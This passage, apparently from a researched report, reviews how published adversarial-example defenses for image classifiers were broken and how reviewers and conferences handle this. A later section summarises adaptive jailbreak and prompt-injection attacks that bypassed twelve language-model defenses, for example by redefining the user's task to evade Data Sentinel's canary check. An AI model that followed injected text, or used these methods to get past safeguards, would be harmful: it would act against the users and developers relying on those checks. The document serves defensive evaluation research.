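Carlini and colleagues asked readers not to treat the list as a scorecard. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and pointed out that some of the strongest defenses don't satisfy all of them. They also urged designers to release code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defenses than evaluating them.

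### Thirteen more defenses

Almost no defense paper contained an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke all of them with well-known tools. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counts three of the thirteen papers as having no adaptive attack. The other ten had tried one and failed. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers, all but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

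One of the thirteen defenses uses error-correcting codes. It assigns each class a binary codeword and trains a separate network to predict each bit. It then chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. An attacker should have to flip several bits at once, which means fooling several networks that have learned different tasks.

The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a bound of 0.5. That is far too high for a bound at which the attacker can turn every image grey and leave the classifier to guess, and it suggests gradient masking. The defense's designers noted that accuracy fell steeply as the bound grew, and they took this as "crucial evidence" that they were not relying on gradient masking.

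The cause was in the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, and then through a logarithm, a softmax and, for the attack's loss, another logarithm. Some of these operations nearly cancel out mathematically, but in computer arithmetic they made the gradients extremely unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used the logit loss from the 2017 Carlini and Wagner attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual bound fell from the reported 57% to under 20%. It fell to under 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarted five times for each, and kept any image that fooled the model at any step.

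A detector called The Odds are Odd failed for a different reason. It adds noise to an input and rejects the input if the logits shift in a suspicious way. Its designers had tested it against PGD averaged over the noise, which appeared to be an adaptive attack. But even with averaging, PGD pushes the model towards extreme confidence in the wrong class, which was one of the things that set off the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead made PGD reproduce the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught only 17% of the resulting adversarial examples, and none once they averaged this new loss over the noise. Reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without checking what the new defense responds to, was a common mistake in the papers they studied.

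### What AutoAttack can replace

Even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidance got evaluations wrong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

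Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, resuming from the best point so far. The second version also replaces the usual loss with a ratio of logit differences. In its basic form, for a correctly classified image whose three largest logits are $z_1 > z_2 > z_3$, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

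Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give −0.6, as do logits of 500, 200 and 0. Inflating the logits, as defensive distillation did, therefore no longer makes a defense look robust. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The variety of attacks mattered a great deal, as one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. The adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

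A reviewer can reasonably ask for AutoAttack in place of a badly tuned PGD run, but it can't replace an attack designed for an unfamiliar defense. Croce and Hein themselves propose it as a minimum test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, which excludes defenses with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop. These exclusions roughly correspond to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

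AutoAttack can overestimate the accuracy of even a defense that meets these rules. k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, with the stated aim of making gradients useless. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy for one model, and AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounted for more than 10 points of that drop after the gradient-based attacks had run, which should not happen if those attacks are working well. Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once and got 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for k-Winners Take All that averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially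 trained version to 0.16%.

### Testing the attack

All of these methods leave a skeptical reviewer with an awkward job. To refute a defense, someone has to break it, which can take weeks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare this to having to prove the opposite of a theorem when it should be enough to point out an error in the proof. In 2022 they proposed a way to find the error. It plants an adversarial example in the model and checks whether the designers' own attack can find it:

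1. Take a test image and generate random variants, some well inside the bound and some exactly on its edge.
2. Keep the defended network but remove its last layer. Train a new last layer to separate the inner variants from those on the edge.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every variant on the edge is an adversarial example for the original image, since it lies within the bound and gets a different label.
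4. Run the designers' attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
5. Repeat for many images. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them and does clearly better than random guessing.

An attack that fails the test has missed an adversarial example that was certain to exist, so its failure against the real defense is little evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, several of which Tramèr and colleagues had also broken. Eleven of the original evaluations failed it, including those of the error-correcting codes and k-Winners Take All defenses.

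One of the eleven defenses, a training method by Sarkar and coauthors with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, had not yet been broken. The attack used to evaluate it found the planted examples only 4% of the time, because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics keep updating, which changed the model during the search. With the statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and cut robust accuracy to 1% or less.

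Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label rather than from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't expose this bug because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing found them more than 75% of the time. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to distrust a paper, though passing it doesn't show that the attack is strong enough. The test also needs adjusting for networks with an unusual last layer.

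### Nothing to publish

Designers have little reason to run such tests voluntarily. Carlini describes someone who has spent six months building a defense. A serious attempt to break it takes more time, and if the attempt succeeds there is no paper, because conferences rarely accept negative results. He doesn't think anyone sets out to do a poor evaluation, but strong attacks are the easiest work to cut when no one requires them.

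Peer review doesn't reliably catch broken defenses. Carlini estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each received 50 to 100 defense papers at a time, and there weren't enough people who knew how to check them, so some broken defenses would be accepted by luck alone. In his experience, reviewers also rejected careful papers with narrow claims, such as a defense against an attacker with limited access, and accepted papers that claimed high accuracy against every attacker. Nearly all of these broad claims had turned out to be false, so reviewers were favoring the papers most likely to be wrong. That is one experienced attacker's impression, and he offers no data on rejected papers. But it fits what he and his coauthors found in the thirteen accepted papers, where many of the defenses depended on gradient masking despite lengthy arguments that they did not.

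## Defenses broken since 2023 and what the Symposium asks of authors

The two Symposium papers with mathematically impossible results appeared years after Carlini and colleagues had published their checklist. Carlini broke both defenses.

### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian (Symposium 2023) protects a classifier with a secret. Its designers, Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen, train one network $f$ to do two jobs. On an ordinary image, it gives the correct label. On an image with a secret pattern stamped over some of its pixels, it gives a different label, following a secret reshuffling of the classes. A plain 7 might get "7" and a stamped 7 "2". To classify an image $x$, the server computes

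$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big),$$

where $t$ stamps the image and $P^{-1}$ undoes the reshuffling. The attacker may know $f$ completely, but changes that fool $f$ on the plain image should fail once the server has stamped it.

The attacker may also send images to the server and see the logits that come back. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, used these answers to recover the whole secret:

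1. Find the stamped pixels. Send an all-black MNIST image, then 784 images with one white pixel each. If the logits stay the same, the stamp covers that pixel.
2. Find the reshuffling. For every pair of classes, spend ten PGD steps on $f$ looking for a single change that turns images of one class into the other. The network has learned to switch each class to its secret counterpart when it sees the stamp, so that switch is the easiest to cause.
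3. Find the pattern. Use gradient descent to look for pixel values that reproduce the server's answers from step 1.

All three steps worked perfectly on each of 100 test models. Once the secret is known, ordinary attacks can be used again. On the designers' models, at a bound of 0.25, the attack produced Carlini's chosen label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. The designers had claimed 98% robustness but acknowledged that the attack works.

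They had argued that an attacker would need to hack the server to get the secret, but never tried to extract it with queries, a test the 2019 guidance recommends. Their charts contained other warning signs. They reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with changes of 2.0 per pixel, although a change of 1.0 is enough to replace any image with any other. They also reported a success rate below 15% for an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image, although almost all MNIST digits lie entirely within that area.

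GPT-4 wrote the attack code from Carlini's instructions. Carlini supplied the ideas, some of which failed, and fixed simple bugs by hand. He had no doubt he could have written the code faster himself.

### Sabre

Sabre (Symposium 2024) filters noise out of an input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers, Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, reported accuracy far above 10% on MNIST at a perturbation bound of 0.5. That bound lets an attacker turn every image grey, which should reduce any classifier to guessing, with about 10% accuracy. On a set of spoken commands, they reported 83.57% accuracy without an attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Carlini points out that their attack was less effective than leaving the recordings unchanged.

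Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of the code, each with a tiny change.

| Version | Why the designers' attack failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA replaced a useful gradient with a worse one | Removed BPDA | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% on CIFAR-10, about 79% on MNIST |
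| Third | Another rounding step had a gradient of zero | Skipped the step during the attack | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100%, for unknown reasons | Reversed the direction of every PGD step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The second version turned every MNIST pixel fully black or white, which alone limits attacks to a 13% success rate. Adding Sabre raised that rate to 21%, so Sabre does not account for the 79%.

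Diallo and Patras replied that the limit at 0.5 is theoretically sound but doesn't guarantee that any attack will find the necessary changes. That is true, but it means their figure measured the weakness of the attack. They said accuracy was higher under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and the unaltered recordings contain noise too. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several standard attacks for each input, and they considered an attack designed against Sabre outside the paper's scope.

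By Carlini's account, they also told him that rounding had always been part of the defense and was too minor to describe in the paper. They later contradicted this by telling him that the fourth version, which has no rounding, was the one used in the original experiments. Before the third version appeared, Carlini had emailed them six times in six weeks and asked the Symposium's program chairs for help, without result.

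### What reviewers can demand

The Symposium reviewed Sabre under new rules, which its organizers had adopted because they thought reviewers were asking for too much. In *CFP Changes for the 2024 Conference*, the organizers wrote that reviewers had so far accepted only about 1.5% of the 2023 submissions outright and another 5% on condition of revisions. They abolished major and minor revisions, leaving only acceptance and rejection. Each accepted paper now appears with a meta-review, a public statement of up to 500 words on why the committee accepted it and what concerns remain. The organizers hoped that reviewers who could put their criticism on record would be more willing to accept imperfect papers.

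They also told reviewers not to review papers they had already rejected at another conference, to stop people from blocking competitors or repeating petty demands. But few people can spot a weak evaluation of a defense, and under this rule someone who rejected a paper elsewhere for that reason can no longer warn the Symposium as a reviewer.

The 2026 call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, doesn't require authors to test a defense with adaptive attacks, and neither does the 2027 call. Under both calls, authors do risk rejection without review if they use the wrong template, omit a researcher ID number or fail to disclose their use of language models. The calls cover all of computer security and don't prescribe experiments for other fields either. The organizers almost certainly know about the guidance, since Papernot, who helped write it, was one of the two program chairs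 for 2026.

Individual reviewers therefore have to ask for an adaptive attack. A reviewer who notices that one is missing has three options:

- **Reject the paper.** The authors must then wait until a year after their original submission before they can resubmit it to the Symposium.
- **Ask for the attack during the rebuttal**, when authors answer reviewers' questions. In 2026, authors and reviewers could exchange anonymous messages for almost two weeks and discuss new results that helped to clarify open questions. But the committee still had to judge the paper as submitted. For 2027, it may also consider new material that reviewers explicitly request, provided it has assigned the paper an interactive rebuttal. Authors who add material that nobody requested face immediate rejection.
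- **Accept the paper and list the missing attack as a concern.** The authors can then run the attack to have the concern removed, publish a reply of up to 500 words, or do nothing.

The 2027 rebuttal rule is the most useful of these for a defense paper. Carlini estimates that breaking a published defense typically takes a few hours, so designers could run a serious attack in the time available. Listing a concern after acceptance gives them much less reason to try, because a successful attack would refute their own accepted paper.

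Sharing code is a limited safeguard against faulty evaluations. Both calls strongly encourage authors to submit code and data, known as artifacts, but don't require it. After acceptance, a separate committee checks the artifacts if the authors ask. Under the 2027 artifact rules, it awards its "reproduced" badge if it repeats the experiments and gets results that support the paper's main claims. Repeating a faulty attack gives the same faulty result, so this check wouldn't have exposed the misplaced BPDA in Sabre's first version. It could have caught the discrepancy in the fourth version, on which Carlini ran the designers' own attack and measured 100% accuracy instead of the paper's 93%. The rules also require a permanent public copy of the code, which would make it harder to dispute which version the authors had used.

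### A bug in the attack

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which did not appear at the Symposium. It gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several of the network's layers. The combining operation, called CrossMax, keeps a few overconfident layers from deciding the result. That November, Jie Zhang and three coauthors, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported that they had reduced the defense's accuracy to almost zero.

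In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reran the attack and found that it changed images far more than the bound of 8/255 allowed. The attack consisted of up to 20 rounds of PGD, each starting from the result of the last. It applied the bound to the change from each round's starting image, when it should have applied it to the change from the original. Fort measured a largest change of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr promptly acknowledged the error.

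They then corrected the attack and worked with a second team that had been attacking the defense independently. Their joint paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), puts the original excess at 10 times the bound. The table gives the accuracy they measured on 100 test images. From plain PGD onwards, each row adds to the attack in the row above. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

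| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a logit loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6% when an image counted as broken if either team's attack fooled the model. CrossMax had been masking the gradients. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing it with a simple average while making the adversarial examples, then testing them on the unmodified defense. Zhang and colleagues also ran the planted-example test from Zimmermann and colleagues on the designers' evaluation, which failed because it found only 60% of the planted examples.

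Fort maintains that the defense is still somewhat robust. He measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under properly bounded attacks, using a stronger model that combines all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues had trained their models with the public code because the stronger ones weren't available, so the two results, both far below 48%, don't contradict each other.

He also questions whether every successful attack should count as an error by the model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had. Two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own changes to images resembled the new class. But if the changes do alter what people see, a perfect classifier would also fail the standard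 test at 8/255.

Anyone with the altered images could easily prove the original mistake by subtracting the unaltered images and finding the largest difference. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original data and defense.

### Twelve language model defenses

Defenses for language models face two main threats. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in an email, web page or other data that the model reads, to make it act against the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against these threats. USENIX Security, another leading security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

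Their attacks all try candidate texts, score the results and use the scores to write better candidates. They did this in four ways: gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the variations, and a competition for human attackers that drew over 500 participants. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

| Approach | Defense | Success of automated attacks |
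|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A test the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues also found low rates when they ran a fixed set of attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, with some as low as 1%. The rows come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses.

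Data Sentinel, presented at the Symposium in 2025, prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, Data Sentinel rejects the text because it has probably taken control of the model. The designers tested the defense against attacks adapted to it and reported that it missed almost none. The reinforcement learning attack evaded it by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The protected model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

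MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. Giving the attacker knowledge of this design raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%.

Testing these defenses is harder than testing image classifiers. Text has no equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel, and even a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. GCG, a gradient attack on language models, uses about 256,000 queries to optimize a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable. On a selected group of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images. Scoring is also hard because the models that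 judge whether an attack worked can themselves be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Many designers avoid these difficulties by testing against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. They still see some value in detectors, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

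### Automating the attacker

Reviewing would be easier if software could carry out adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible in 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can do this. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter them, and must return altered images that fool the model. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as clean, simple exercises for a course.

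In March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a working single-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. Obfuscated gradients caused some of the later failures, and the model never found a remedy for them, although the 2018 paper had described several.

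Scores rose within months. At the ICML conference that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and their best combination of agents broke 37%. No one seems to have published newer results on the benchmark, and these models are now several generations old, so current agents would probably score much higher. In related work on language models, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (*Claudini*) had an AI agent devise new attack algorithms that clearly outperformed all existing ones.

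The March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a conference could run one on every defense submitted with code. Reviewers could confirm a successful attack by checking the altered images themselves. If the agent failed, they would still have to consider whether a better attacker would have succeeded.
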